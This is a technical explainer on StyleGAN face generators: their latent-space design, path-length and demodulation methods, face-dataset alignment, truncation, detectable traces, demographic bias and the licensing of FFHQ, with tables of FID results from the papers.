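The distribution of $z$ is fixed in advance, which causes problems when some combinations of attributes are missing from the training data. Suppose a quarter of the people in the training photographs are men and half of all the people have long hair, but none of the men do. The most convenient latent code would have independent numbers for sex and hair length. But then one code in eight would produce a long-haired man, and the discriminator would learn that such faces are always fake. To match the data, the generator has to distort its mapping from $z$ to faces so that this combination disappears. Moving in a straight line through $z$ then changes several attributes at once, which researchers call entanglement.

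The mapping network determines the distribution of $w$ during training, so the distribution can leave the corner for long-haired men empty and keep the two directions straight. This is not guaranteed, but Karras and colleagues argue that training favors it, since realistic images should be easier to generate from a code whose attributes are separate.

### Perceptual path length

To test the argument, they needed a measure of entanglement. If a space is badly entangled, a straight path between two faces may pass through features that neither has. Two people without glasses might briefly acquire them halfway. *Perceptual path length* measures how much the image changes along such a path:

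$$l_W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\, d\big(g(w_t),\, g(w_{t+\epsilon})\big)\right], \qquad w_t = (1-t)\,w_1 + t\,w_2$$

To measure perceptual path length, the program picks two random codes $w_1$ and $w_2$, goes a random fraction $t$ of the way from one to the other, and generates an image with the synthesis network $g$. It then moves a further $\epsilon = 0.0001$ of the way and generates another. The function $d$ compares the two images using features from an image-recognition network, weighted to agree with human judgements of similarity. Because $d$ grows with the square of the change, the program divides by $\epsilon^2$, so a difference of 0.000002 counts as a length of 200. The published figures are averages over 100,000 pairs of images, cropped to the face, and lower is better. When the codes come from $z$ instead of $w$, the program follows an arc rather than a straight line.

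The traditional generator had a path length of 412.0. The style-based generator had a slightly worse path length of 446.2 without noise and 200.5 with it, so the mapping network and the styles did not shorten the path by themselves. A likely reason is that without noise the generator has to place every hair using $w$, so even a tiny step in $w$ rearranges the hair. Adding mixing regularisation then lengthened the path to 234.0.

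The second measure, linear separability, shows more benefit from the styles. For each of 40 attributes, such as male or female, it tests how well a flat boundary through the latent space separates faces that have the attribute from faces that don't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 1. The traditional generator scored 10.78 and the style-based one 3.61, even without noise.

They also varied the depth of the mapping network, and added one to a traditional generator:

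| Generator | Mapping layers | Measured in | FID | Path length | Separability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional | 0 | z | 5.25 | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Traditional | 8 | z | 4.87 | 896.2 | 170.29 |
| Traditional | 8 | w | 4.87 | 324.5 | 6.52 |
| Style-based | 0 | z | 5.06 | 283.5 | 9.88 |
| Style-based | 1 | w | 4.60 | 219.9 | 6.81 |
| Style-based | 2 | w | 4.43 | 217.8 | 6.25 |
| Style-based | 8 | w | 4.40 | 234.0 | 3.79 |

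The best evidence for the argument comes from the traditional generator. Adding a mapping network made its $z$ far more entangled, but its $w$ was less entangled than the original $z$, and its FID improved. The case for eight layers is weaker, since two layers gave nearly the same FID and a slightly shorter perceptual path. Only separability clearly improved with the other six.

The advantage of $w$ for editing images may be modest. *Gradient-Guided Exploration of Generative Model's Latent Space for Controlled Iris Image Augmentations* (2025) used gradients to change chosen attributes of generated irises. Moving through $z$ or $w$ gave images of about the same quality and preserved identity equally well, but the search reached its target faster in $w$.

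### StyleGAN's FID, step by step

Karras and colleagues started from the 2017 generator and changed it in five steps, on both CelebA-HQ and FFHQ:

| Configuration, each row adding to the one above | CelebA-HQ | FFHQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Progressive GAN of 2017 | 7.79 | 8.04 |
| B. Tuning, smoother resizing, longer training | 6.11 | 5.25 |
| C. Mapping network and styles | 5.34 | 4.85 |
| D. Learned constant in place of the old input | 5.07 | 4.88 |
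| E. Noise | 5.06 | 4.42 |
| F. Mixing regularisation | 5.17 | 4.40 |

On FFHQ, step B also replaced the Wasserstein loss with the non-saturating loss and the R1 penalty.

Some steps had different effects on the two datasets. Noise improved FID by 0.46 on FFHQ but by only 0.01 on CelebA-HQ, and mixing regularisation made CelebA-HQ slightly worse. Differences of a few hundredths mean little, since scores for the same design can vary by half a point between papers. The 2017 paper reported 7.30 on CelebA-HQ for the design that scores 7.79 here.

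All these figures are for faces generated without truncation, which pulls latent codes towards the average to get cleaner images. The sample faces in the paper do use truncation. Training took about a week on eight V100 GPUs.

### The droplet

Many people noticed that StyleGAN's images contained small blobs that looked like drops of water. Nvidia's researchers investigated them in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, the December 2019 paper that introduced StyleGAN2. Even when the finished face had no visible droplet, there was one in every feature map inside the generator from around 64×64 resolution onward, and it grew stronger at higher resolutions. This was puzzling because a discriminator should easily learn to spot such a regular flaw.

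The researchers attributed the droplets to AdaIN, which normalises each feature map separately and so destroys information about the maps' relative strengths. The generator can get around this by creating a droplet, a spike whose size controls the strength of the rest of the map after normalisation. For example, a 64×64 map with half its pixels at 1 and half at −1 has a standard deviation of 1. Adding 640 to a single pixel raises the standard deviation to about 10, so normalisation shrinks all the other pixels about tenfold.

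Two observations support this explanation. First, the droplets disappeared completely when the researchers removed the normalisation. Second, the generator had come to depend on the droplet. In perhaps one image in a thousand it failed to form, and the face came out badly corrupted. In one such image, the facial features inside the network became too strong just after the point where the droplet should have appeared.

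### Weight demodulation

Simply deleting the normalisation would have removed the droplets and slightly improved FID, but ruined style mixing. A style can amplify a feature map tenfold or more, and without normalisation that amplification carries into every later layer.

StyleGAN2 instead applies the style to the weights of the convolution. If $w_{ijk}$ is the weight that connects input map $i$ to output map $j$ at position $k$ of the filter (not the latent code $w$), and $s_i$ is the style's scale for input map $i$, then

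$$w'_{ijk} = s_i\, w_{ijk} \qquad\qquad w''_{ijk} = \frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (w'_{ijk})^2 + \epsilon}}$$

The first step, *modulation*, has the same effect as scaling the input maps. The second, *demodulation*, divides by the standard deviation that the output would have if the inputs were independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

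Suppose an output map depends on two input maps with a weight of 1 each, and the style's scales are 3 and 4. The modulated weights are then 3 and 4, and dividing them by the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 5, gives final weights of 0.6 and 0.8. Scales of 30 and 40 would give the same result. So the style still determines the balance between the input maps but cannot increase the output's overall magnitude.

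AdaIN measures the contents of each feature map, whereas demodulation uses only the weights and an assumption about typical inputs. With demodulation, a spike in a map no longer changes the scaling of the other pixels, and the droplets disappeared. FID only fell from 4.40 to 4.39, even though the droplets had appeared in most of the images.

### Path length regularisation

FID also failed to capture a difference in shape. The researchers compared two generators of cat pictures, both with an FID of 8.53. The one that produced cat-shaped animals more often had a perceptual path length of 387, compared with 924 for the other. FID relies on a network that responds more to texture than to shape, so a misshapen animal with convincing fur can score well.

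In the StyleGAN2 paper, Karras et al. suggest why a short perceptual path length goes with good images. When the discriminator penalises broken images, the generator can improve most quickly by stretching the region of latent space that produces good ones. This would squeeze the broken images into small regions where the picture changes very fast, and these distortions would build up and harm training. The paper does not test this hypothesis directly.

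Minimising path length outright would be a mistake, since a generator that always made the same face would have a path length of zero. The regulariser instead pushes every step of a given size in the latent space to change the image by the same amount:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w,y}\left(\left\|J_w^T\, y\right\| - a\right)^2$$

$J_w$ is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the latent code $w$, and $y$ is an image of random noise. The length $\|J_w^T y\|$ measures how sensitive the image is to the code in a random direction, and $a$ is the running average of that length. The penalty is smallest when the sensitivity is the same at every $w$ and in every direction. Backpropagation can compute the product $J_w^T y$ without constructing the full matrix, which would be enormous.

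To save time, the training program calculated this penalty only once every 8 batches, and the R1 penalty once every 16. This technique, called lazy regularisation, did no measurable harm.

On faces, the penalty shortened the path from 158.0 to 122.5 and left FID about the same. On photographs of cars, which vary more, it also shortened the path but worsened FID from 2.83 to 3.43. A smoother generator also made it easier to find a code that reproduced a given image. For StyleGAN2 faces, a search could nearly always find a code that reproduced the image almost perfectly, but its reconstructions of real photographs clearly differed from the originals. Someone with the network could therefore tell whether it had generated an image, which was not reliably possible with the original StyleGAN.

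### Dropping progressive growing

"Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN", the StyleGAN2 paper, reports far more fine detail in the generator's middle layers than those layers needed. This fits the paper's explanation of why progressive growing left eyes and teeth stuck in place. The goal was to keep the shift from coarse to fine during training without adding layers along the way.

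*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* compares three designs for each network, training all nine combinations at full size from the start. With the old designs for both networks, FID was 4.32, almost the same as the 4.34 with progressive growing. By 2019, therefore, progressive growing no longer improved FID on faces. Path length, however, worsened from 122.5 to 265 without it. The best combination brought path length back to about 125 and lowered FID to 3.31. In this combination, the generator outputs a small colour image at each resolution, then enlarges these images and adds them together. The discriminator uses residual connections, which add the input of each block to its output.

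Because the generator added up images from each resolution, the researchers could measure how much each one contributed. Low resolutions dominated early in training, and the emphasis later moved to higher ones, much as in progressive growing. But even at the end, the 1024×1024 layers contributed little, so the faces were in effect sharpened 512×512 images. The researchers took this as a sign that the networks were too small and doubled the number of feature maps in layers at 64×64 and above, which increased the generator from 25 to 30 million weights. The highest resolution then contributed much more, and FID fell to 2.84.

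| Configuration, each row adding to the one above | FID | Path length | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StyleGAN | 4.40 | 212.1 | 0.721 | 0.399 |
| Weight demodulation | 4.39 | 175.4 | 0.702 | 0.425 |
| Lazy regularisation | 4.38 | 158.0 | 0.719 | 0.427 |
| Path length regularisation | 4.34 | 122.5 | 0.715 | 0.418 |
| No progressive growing, new network designs | 3.31 | 124.5 | 0.705 | 0.449 |
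| Larger networks (StyleGAN2) | 2.84 | 145.0 | 0.689 | 0.492 |
| For comparison: StyleGAN with larger networks | 3.98 | 199.2 | 0.716 | 0.422 |

Precision is the share of generated faces that resemble the training photographs, and recall is the share of training photographs that the generator could have produced. StyleGAN2 improved recall but lost a little precision, so by these measures its faces were more varied but not individually more realistic. The path lengths here are measured over the whole image, not only the face, so they are not comparable with the 2018 figures.

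The final face model took nine days to train on eight V100 GPUs and used 0.68 megawatt-hours of electricity. The whole project, including failed and exploratory runs, used 132 megawatt-hours.

*Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) showed that details in StyleGAN2's images still stayed at the same pixels when the head moved. StyleGAN3, the model it introduced, filtered the signals inside the generator so that hair and skin texture moved with the head. The teeth still did not turn properly, and Karras and colleagues suspected that the discriminator was biased toward front teeth in certain positions. If so, progressive growing was not the only cause of the problem.

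*StyleGAN-XL* (2022) brought back progressive growing to speed up and improve training of a StyleGAN3 generator on ImageNet's varied photographs.

### Later generators, with and without styles

Karras and colleagues concluded in 2018 that the traditional generator was "in every way inferior to a style-based design". In 2025, Huang and colleagues tested this claim by stripping StyleGAN2 of its mapping network, styles, demodulation and noise, along with several training tricks such as minibatch standard deviation. In short training runs on FFHQ at 256×256, FID worsened from 7.52 to 12.46. Because they removed everything at once, this change does not show how much the styles alone contributed. A better loss then reduced FID to 11.65, and modern network blocks, still without styles, reduced it to 7.05. Fully trained, their model scored 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

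So a generator without styles can still produce better faces by FID, but it gives users less control. Huang and colleagues say their model is not suitable for image editing as it stands.

Other recent GANs keep a simplified version of the idea. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) replaces the convolutions with transformer blocks, the type of network behind large language models, but a small mapping network still produces a $w$ that scales the channels of every block. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) questions whether a generator with several output stages works from coarse to fine. The researchers trained a transformer GAN whose discriminator judged the image at each resolution separately. The early images often differed from the final one by more than 80 percent of its magnitude, and later stages largely redrew the picture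 instead of refining it. Penalizing differences from the final image made the stages agree more closely.

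## Aligned face datasets and how narrow the task was

All of these generators learned from pictures in which one face fills most of the frame. By 2017 the pictures were also aligned, meaning that software had rotated, scaled and cropped every photograph so that the eyes and mouth fell in nearly the same place. A generator trained on such pictures never has to learn that a face can appear in a corner, far away or at a slant.

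| Dataset | Images | Size in pixels | Source | Alignment | Filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toronto Face Database (first GAN, 2014) | 112,234 | 48×48, grey | Older collections of facial expressions | Not described in the GAN paper | Not described in the GAN paper |
| DCGAN's faces (2015) | About 350,000 | 64×64 for training | Web searches for 10,000 people | Boxes from a face detector | Minimum resolution |
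| CelebA | 202,599 | 43×55 to 6732×8984 | Photographs of celebrities | Marked eyes and mouths | Very mixed quality |
| CelebA-HQ (2017) | 30,000 | 1024×1024 | CelebA | Crop based on eyes and mouth | Sharpest 15 percent |
| FFHQ (2018) | 70,000 | 1024×1024 | Flickr | Crop based on facial landmarks | Software, then human checkers |

For DCGAN, Radford and colleagues took people's names from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and collected 3 million images by searching the web for those names. They ran a face detector over the images and kept the boxes with enough pixels. They describe no further alignment, and a detector's box roughly centers the face but doesn't straighten a tilted head.

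CelebA was an easy dataset even before Nvidia processed it. In *High-Resolution Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Curtó, Zarza and Kim described its faces as mainly frontal, with very controlled lighting. They judged it considerably easier than their own 14,248 Flickr faces, which included four ethnic groups in roughly equal numbers and more varied poses and cameras.

### How Nvidia made CelebA-HQ

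Some of the original CelebA photographs show crowds, and others only part of a face. In 2017 Karras and colleagues turned them into uniform portraits:

1. Run each photograph through a network that removes the artefacts of JPEG compression.
2. Enlarge it fourfold with another network, which fills in plausible detail. Its developers had trained it adversarially, like a GAN.
3. If the face comes too close to the edge, extend the picture by mirroring its borders, and blur the added part so that it looks like an out-of-focus background.
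4. Use the marked eyes and mouth to choose a square around the face, tilted to match the head.
5. Stretch the square to 4096×4096 pixels, then shrink it to 1024×1024.
6. Score all 202,599 results for image quality and keep the best 30,000.

Some of the fine detail that the 2017 generator learned to imitate came from the neural network used to enlarge the photos rather than from a camera. A 256×256-pixel area of the original photo was enough to fill a 1024×1024 portrait.

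The quality score depends on an image's frequencies, meaning its mix of broad shading and fine detail. It is higher for images with a wide range of frequencies, which penalises blur, and for images with a similar mix in every direction, which penalises regular patterns such as printing dots. Karras and colleagues settled on 30,000 photographs as a compromise between variety and quality because that number appeared to give the best results. They therefore tuned the choice of photographs as part of the method, much like a learning rate.

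The images in FFHQ came from Flickr. According to Nvidia's web page for the dataset, *Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ)*, the dlib software library located 68 landmarks on each face, and a script aligned and cropped the pictures. After automatic filtering, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, removed statues, paintings and photographs of photographs. FFHQ varied much more than CelebA-HQ in age, ethnicity and background, and included more glasses and hats.

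### The crop formula on an example

Call the positions of the eyes $e_0$ and $e_1$ and those of the corners of the mouth $m_0$ and $m_1$. The CelebA-HQ formula first computes the arrow from one eye to the other, $x'$, and the arrow from the middle of the mouth to the middle of the eyes, $y'$:

$$x' = e_1 - e_0 \qquad\qquad y' = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_0 + e_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_0 + m_1)$$

The centre $c$ and the side $s$ of the square are then

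$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_0 + e_1) - 0.1\,y' \qquad\qquad s = \max(4.0\,|x'|,\; 3.6\,|y'|)$$

Suppose the eyes are at (400, 500) and (600, 500) and the corners of the mouth at (430, 720) and (570, 720), counting pixels from the top left. Then $x'$ is (200, 0) and $y'$ is (0, −220). The centre is (500, 500) − (0, −22) = (500, 522), slightly below the eyes. The side is 800, the larger of 800 and 792.

The square therefore runs from 100 to 900 across and from 122 to 922 down. Enlarging it to 1024 pixels multiplies every distance by 1.28, which puts the eyes near (384, 484) and (640, 484).

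The formula takes the larger of two lengths to allow for turned heads. If this person looks to one side until the eyes are only 120 pixels apart in the photograph, a square based on the eyes alone would be 480 pixels wide and would cut off the chin. The distance from eyes to mouth hardly changes, so the formula gives 792 pixels instead. In the aligned image, the eyes are then 155 pixels apart rather than 256, but at the same height as before. For any face whose mouth is straight below its eyes, the midpoint between the eyes lies on the vertical centre line, between 484 and 512 pixels from the top.

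### Training without alignment

Photographs of faces vary with the person and with where the photographer stood. Alignment removes much of the second kind of variation by giving the faces roughly the same position, size and tilt. Each cell of the generator's early 4×4 or 8×8 grid then nearly always covers the same part of a head, so the network can use its capacity to model how that part looks. The autoencoder faces of 2015 already showed this benefit, since they were sharp only in the middle, where the faces were aligned.

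When they introduced StyleGAN3 in 2021, Karras and colleagues also tested generators on unaligned faces. They cropped the FFHQ photographs again without straightening the heads, and shifted each crop at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percent of its width. They did the same with MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces from works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art. One version of StyleGAN3 can shift its whole picture smoothly, and the other can also rotate it. The table gives the FID of each generator:

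| Generator | FFHQ, aligned | FFHQ, unaligned | MetFaces, aligned | MetFaces, unaligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StyleGAN2, with a modified input | 2.70 | 3.79 | 15.22 | 18.98 |
| StyleGAN3, shifts only | 2.79 | 3.67 | 15.11 | 18.75 |
| StyleGAN3, shifts and rotations | 3.07 | 3.66 | 15.33 | 18.75 |

Without alignment, StyleGAN2's FID on the Flickr faces was 40 percent higher, but the rotation-equivariant StyleGAN3's was only 19 percent higher. These percentages are rough because the aligned and unaligned scores use different reference pictures. All three generators did worse on both unaligned sets, but none failed, so by 2021 alignment was helpful but not necessary. The test was mild, though, because software had still scaled every face to a standard size and the heads were still roughly upright.

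StyleGAN3 contains a layer that lets each latent code shift and rotate the whole picture before the network adds any detail, which separates a face's position from its appearance. In the same experiments, removing this ability from the finished rotating design worsened FID on unaligned 256×256 faces from 4.50 to 6.48, although adding it halfway through the redesign had improved FID only from 4.78 to 4.64. The result suggests that alignment makes a generator's task easier, because the crop formula has already removed most of the variation in position and angle.

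### Other subjects, one at a time

Nvidia's researchers also trained their generators on subjects other than faces, but always one subject per network. In 2017 Karras and colleagues trained 30 separate networks at 256×256, one for each category of LSUN, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some categories worked better than others. They wrote that true photorealism was still a long way off, partly because the images violated constraints such as some objects having to be straight, but they thought convincing realism might be within reach "especially in CelebA-HQ", the most uniform of their datasets.

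The StyleGAN paper of 2018 gives scores for four subjects:

| Subject | Image size | Length of training, in images | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces (FFHQ) | 1024×1024 | 25 million | 4.40 |
| Bedrooms | 256×256 | 70 million | 2.65 |
| Cars | 512×384 | 46 million | 3.27 |
| Cats | 256×256 | 70 million | 8.53 |

The cat images scored worst by far, even though the cat model received nearly three times as much training as the face model. Karras and colleagues blamed the great variation in poses, zoom levels and backgrounds. The crop formula removes most variation in zoom from face images, and portraits already have a limited range of poses.

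Their explanation is plausible, but FID scores from different datasets can't establish it. StyleGAN scored better on bedrooms than on faces, but the bedroom images have a sixteenth as many pixels. Many of the bedroom photographs also have severe compression artefacts, and the generator reproduced those, which improves the FID score. Karras and colleagues suspected that the bedroom results were close to the best the training photographs allowed. Comparing cats with bedrooms is fairer because image size and length of training were the same, but the reference photographs still differ. Generating a thousand kinds of object with a single network is a broader task than any of these.

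### Truncation

Truncation narrowed the range of faces further. Researchers apply it after training, when they generate pictures to show. In StyleGAN it works on the intermediate code $w$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the average of $w$ over many random latent codes, and $\psi$ is usually between 0 and 1. If one of the 512 numbers in $w$ is 5 and its average is 2, then $\psi = 0.7$ changes it to $2 + 0.7 \times 3 = 4.1$. With $\psi = 1$, $w$ stays the same, and with $\psi = 0$ every code produces the same average face. A negative $\psi$ produces a kind of opposite face, with age, hair length, glasses, head direction and often sex reversed.

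Training sets contain few unusual faces, so generators learn them badly. Truncation improves the average picture by keeping codes close to the average, which mostly avoids those faces. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, showed people pairs of generated faces and asked which was more likely to be fake. Each increase in truncation they tested made the faces more convincing.

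The StyleGAN paper's page of "uncurated" faces uses truncation with $\psi = 0.7$ in the layers from 4×4 to 32×32. This pulls pose, face shape and features towards the average but leaves colours and fine texture alone. The faces were not hand-picked, but they do not show the generator's full range. The paper's FID scores are for untruncated faces, so they do not apply to the faces on this page.

### Traces in the finished faces

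A generator trained on aligned photographs places the eyes where they appear in those photographs. *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (2024) found nearly identical eye positions across GAN-made profile pictures on Twitter, and used this to search for more accounts with such pictures.

*Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild* (2023) describes an earlier detector based on a simple model of the shared alignment. The detector caught 99.5 percent of 3,000 StyleGAN faces and wrongly flagged 1 percent of real ones. It caught 86 percent of GAN faces from other sources, such as the site generated.photos, but failed on faces from diffusion models, which lack the alignment. The fixed eye position therefore comes from particular training photographs and is not common to all generated faces.

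The fixed eye positions in generated faces are also easy to hide. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) found that a rule based on eye position alone raised too many false alarms and missed generated faces that were out of position. Manual inspection of unaligned profile pictures found 303 that were definitely or very likely generated. The owners of malicious accounts had probably moved the faces on purpose.

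The training photographs have much less in common away from the eyes, nose and mouth. StyleGAN portraits often have mismatched earrings, a background that blurs into shapeless texture, or a badly distorted second face at the edge. The crop probably contributes to this. In *FFHQ*, a review for the dataset-tracking site Exposing.ai, Harvey (2023) counts 67,646 photographs behind the 70,000 faces, so some photographs contain several people. Each crop centres one person and cuts through any neighbours at the edge. The generator therefore learns from 70,000 complete faces in the middle but far fewer partial ones at the sides. Some of the smeared backgrounds may also come from the data, because the standard FFHQ script fills missing borders with mirrored, blurred pixels.

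Some faults also remained in the centre of aligned images. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) report in *GAN-generated Faces Detection* that all GANs known at the time, including StyleGAN3, produced irregular pupils, whereas healthy human pupils look round or elliptical.

### Who was in the photographs

Most of the faces also appeared white. Maluleke and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers label the apparent race of 1,000 randomly chosen FFHQ faces. The workers labelled 69 percent as white, 4 percent as Black and 27 percent as neither. These labels record how a face looks to a stranger, and on another dataset the workers' labels matched the existing ones only 76 percent of the time. But *Balanced Face Dataset* (2023) got almost the same result by running a classifier on 10,000 random StyleGAN faces. The classifier labelled 68.4 percent as white, 9.8 percent as Indian, 8.8 percent as Asian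 and 4.5 percent as Black.

The generator could have reproduced this imbalance in the photographs or made it worse. To find out which, Maluleke and colleagues trained a later version of StyleGAN2 on sets of 12,000 faces in which 20, 50 or 80 percent of the people were Black and the rest white. Each time, the generated faces matched the proportions of the training set, within sampling error.

Truncation made sample faces look more convincing, but it also made the racial imbalance worse. With a generator trained on FFHQ, the share of generated faces that looked Black fell from 4 percent without truncation to 0 percent at $\psi = 0.5$. Truncation favours whichever group is in the majority. When 80 percent of the training faces were Black, it increased the share of generated faces that looked Black.

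The discriminator may have a bias of its own. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) found that 74 of the 100 faces scored highest by a StyleGAN3 discriminator trained on FFHQ were white. That alone is weak evidence of bias, since about 69 percent of the faces in FFHQ are white. However, the preference also appeared in a second set of faces, and brightness and skin tone explained only part of it.

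Harvey lists estimated ages for 69,471 of the FFHQ faces. Half are between 18 and 36, and only 4 percent are 60 or older. *Limitations of Face Image Generation* (2023) reports that CelebA is more than 58 percent female. It also trained a StyleGAN on CelebA, and the generated faces that most resembled real ones were mostly female, while the poor ones were mostly male. *Uncovering Bias in Face Generation Models* (2023) also found that models trained on CelebA are biased towards female faces, while those trained on FFHQ are biased towards male ones.

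On its page for the *StyleGAN2 pretrained models*, Nvidia lists one measure against unwanted bias, the use of FFHQ with its "different ages and races". FFHQ was more varied than CelebA-HQ, but a dataset can include every group and still contain very few people from some of them.

Such imbalances were common in face data. *Diversity in Faces* (2019) compared eight prominent datasets, most of them built for face recognition. In six of them, more than 80 percent of the faces had lighter skin. Current image generators have similar problems even without face alignment. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested eight text-to-image models. In three, more than 80 percent of the faces were white, and in six, more than 80 percent looked 20 to 39 years old.

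### Consent and licences

Nvidia collected only Flickr photographs that were in the public domain or under licences that allow free non-commercial use, redistribution and adaptation. Some of these licences require users to credit the photographer and note any changes. Nvidia released the dataset for non-commercial use only.

A Creative Commons licence gives the permission of the copyright holder, usually the photographer, but doesn't show that the person in the picture consented. Open Future (2023) describes the same conflict over MegaFace, a face recognition dataset of 3 million openly licensed photographs.

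Harvey objects that neither the photographers, who had 14,522 Flickr accounts between them, nor their subjects explicitly consented. The objection is stronger for the subjects, since the photographers had chosen licences that permit reuse. An estimated 10,500 of the faces belong to children aged 12 or younger. Harvey also argues that the dataset may breach the requirement to credit photographers, because their names appear only in a metadata file of about 255 megabytes, too large for an ordinary text editor to open.

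To ask Nvidia to remove a photograph, people must first delete it from Flickr, make it private, change its licence or tag it "no_cv", and then send an email. Few people are likely to know that they need to do this. Harvey found that 3,262 of the photographs were no longer public on Flickr by 2019, and 7,734, or 11 percent, by August 2023. All of them were still in FFHQ, because Nvidia distributes its own copies. Even a successful request would not remove the copies on other sites or change a generator already trained on the photograph.

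In March 2022, three years after FFHQ's release, Nvidia added a warning against using it to develop facial recognition. Researchers still use the dataset for other purposes. *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people perceive faces, trained its models on 57,741 FFHQ images and on CelebA.

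## Where the quality gains came from

Better network designs, losses and photographs, more computing power, and more careful tuning could each have improved generated faces. Separating their effects properly would require training each year's networks on every other year's photographs with equal budgets, and nobody seems to have done this. In the partial experiments, which mostly cover the years from 2017 on, most of the measured improvement came from network design and from longer, better-tuned training. New losses and penalties made a large difference in small networks, and later ones mattered mainly because they kept training stable. Tens of thousands of photographs were necessary, but the collections did not grow as the faces improved.

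### What StyleGAN's tuned baseline was worth

Most of StyleGAN's gain in FID came before Karras and colleagues added the styles it is known for. On FFHQ, FID fell from 8.04 to 4.40, a drop of 3.64. The first step, which only tuned the 2017 design, accounts for 2.79 of this, or 77 percent. On CelebA-HQ, it accounts for 1.68 of 2.62, or 64 percent. The mapping network, styles, constant input, noise and mixing regularisation account for the rest.

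That first step involved more than the word "tuning" suggests. On FFHQ, the team replaced the Wasserstein loss, lengthened training from 12 to 25 million images, smoothed the resizing between resolutions and started at 8×8 pixels instead of 4×4. The team trained for longer because FID kept falling for longer under the new loss, so the results don't separate the effects of these two changes. On CelebA-HQ, the loss stayed the same and FID still fell by 1.68, so the other changes, which included a lower learning rate at the two highest resolutions, must have helped considerably.

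These shares of the FID improvement don't measure how much a viewer would notice each change. Removing StyleGAN's visible droplet artifacts, for example, accounts for only 0.01 of the 1.56 points by which StyleGAN2 improved FID. The shares also depend on the order in which the changes were added and on the scale. FID is a squared distance, and taking its square root lowers the tuned baseline's share on FFHQ from 77 to 74 percent.

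FID can improve without the images getting better. Huang and colleagues point out that StyleGAN-XL and similar GANs use a discriminator already trained on ImageNet. Features from that network can leak into the generator and lower its FID, which also relies on a network trained on ImageNet. In earlier tests with human viewers, this leakage did not improve the images.

### Losses after equal tuning

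Papers that introduce a new GAN loss usually show it beating older ones, but the researchers may have spent more effort tuning the new loss. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) gave seven GAN losses the same budget. Six used the same generator and discriminator, similar to DCGAN's. The seventh, BEGAN, needs an autoencoder as its discriminator, so the team built one of similar size. For each loss and dataset, they tried 100 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, then retrained the best one 50 times from different random starting weights. They did the same with a variational autoencoder for comparison. Repeating the study would take almost seven years on a single GPU.

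The table gives the average FID and its standard deviation for handwritten digits and for CelebA faces:

| Loss | Digits (MNIST) | CelebA faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saturating | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| Least-squares | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
| DRAGAN (gradient penalty near the photographs) | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| Wasserstein with weight clipping | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
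| BEGAN (autoencoder as discriminator) | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |
| Wasserstein with gradient penalty | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| Variational autoencoder | 23.8 ± 0.6 | 85.7 ± 3.8 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the losses can reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that none consistently beat the non-saturating loss of 2014. This is true across their four datasets, but it understates the difference on faces, where the Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty scored better than the non-saturating loss, 30.0 against 55.0. That gap is many times larger than the variation between runs. On digits, the same Wasserstein loss did worst of the seven.

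Gradient penalties also improved scores on faces. DRAGAN, which adds a gradient penalty to a standard loss, scored about 13 points better than the non-saturating loss. Replacing weight clipping with a penalty improved the Wasserstein GAN's score by about 11 points. These results suggest that regularisation helped about as much as the choice between the standard and Wasserstein losses. This may be why Nvidia could return to the non-saturating loss for FFHQ in 2018, once it had the R1 penalty.

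No choice of loss brought these small networks close to the FID of 2.27 measured between two sets of 10,000 real CelebA images. Lucic and colleagues warn that the gaps between losses might widen with larger networks and higher resolutions, which they did not test.

A poor loss with a large tuning budget often beat a good one with a small budget, and with small budgets the team could not find statistically significant differences between losses. The settings each loss's inventors recommended were often far from the best. Many of the same researchers wrote in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) that training a GAN takes a lot of tuning and a "non-trivial amount of 'tricks'". *StudioGAN* (2022) put 30 existing GANs into one software library, partly because some practices had made earlier comparisons unfair.

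### Network design and network size

*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* provides one of the cleaner comparisons. It reports the FID of StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 at two network sizes, with all four networks trained on FFHQ.

| Design | Original size | More feature maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StyleGAN | 4.40 | 3.98 |
| StyleGAN2 | 3.31 | 2.84 |

The redesign lowered FID by 1.09 at the original network size and by 1.14 at the larger one. Enlarging the networks lowered it by 0.42 with the old design and by 0.47 with the new one. The redesign therefore reduced FID about two and a half times as much as the extra size did, and combining the two gave about the sum of their separate gains. The redesign also included new regularisation, but nearly all of its gain appeared when the researchers replaced progressive growing with their new network designs.

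The increase in size, however, added only about a fifth to the number of weights, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a tenfold increase would have done. Nvidia's face generators grew only from 23.1 million weights in 2017 to 26.2 million in 2018 and about 30 million in 2019.

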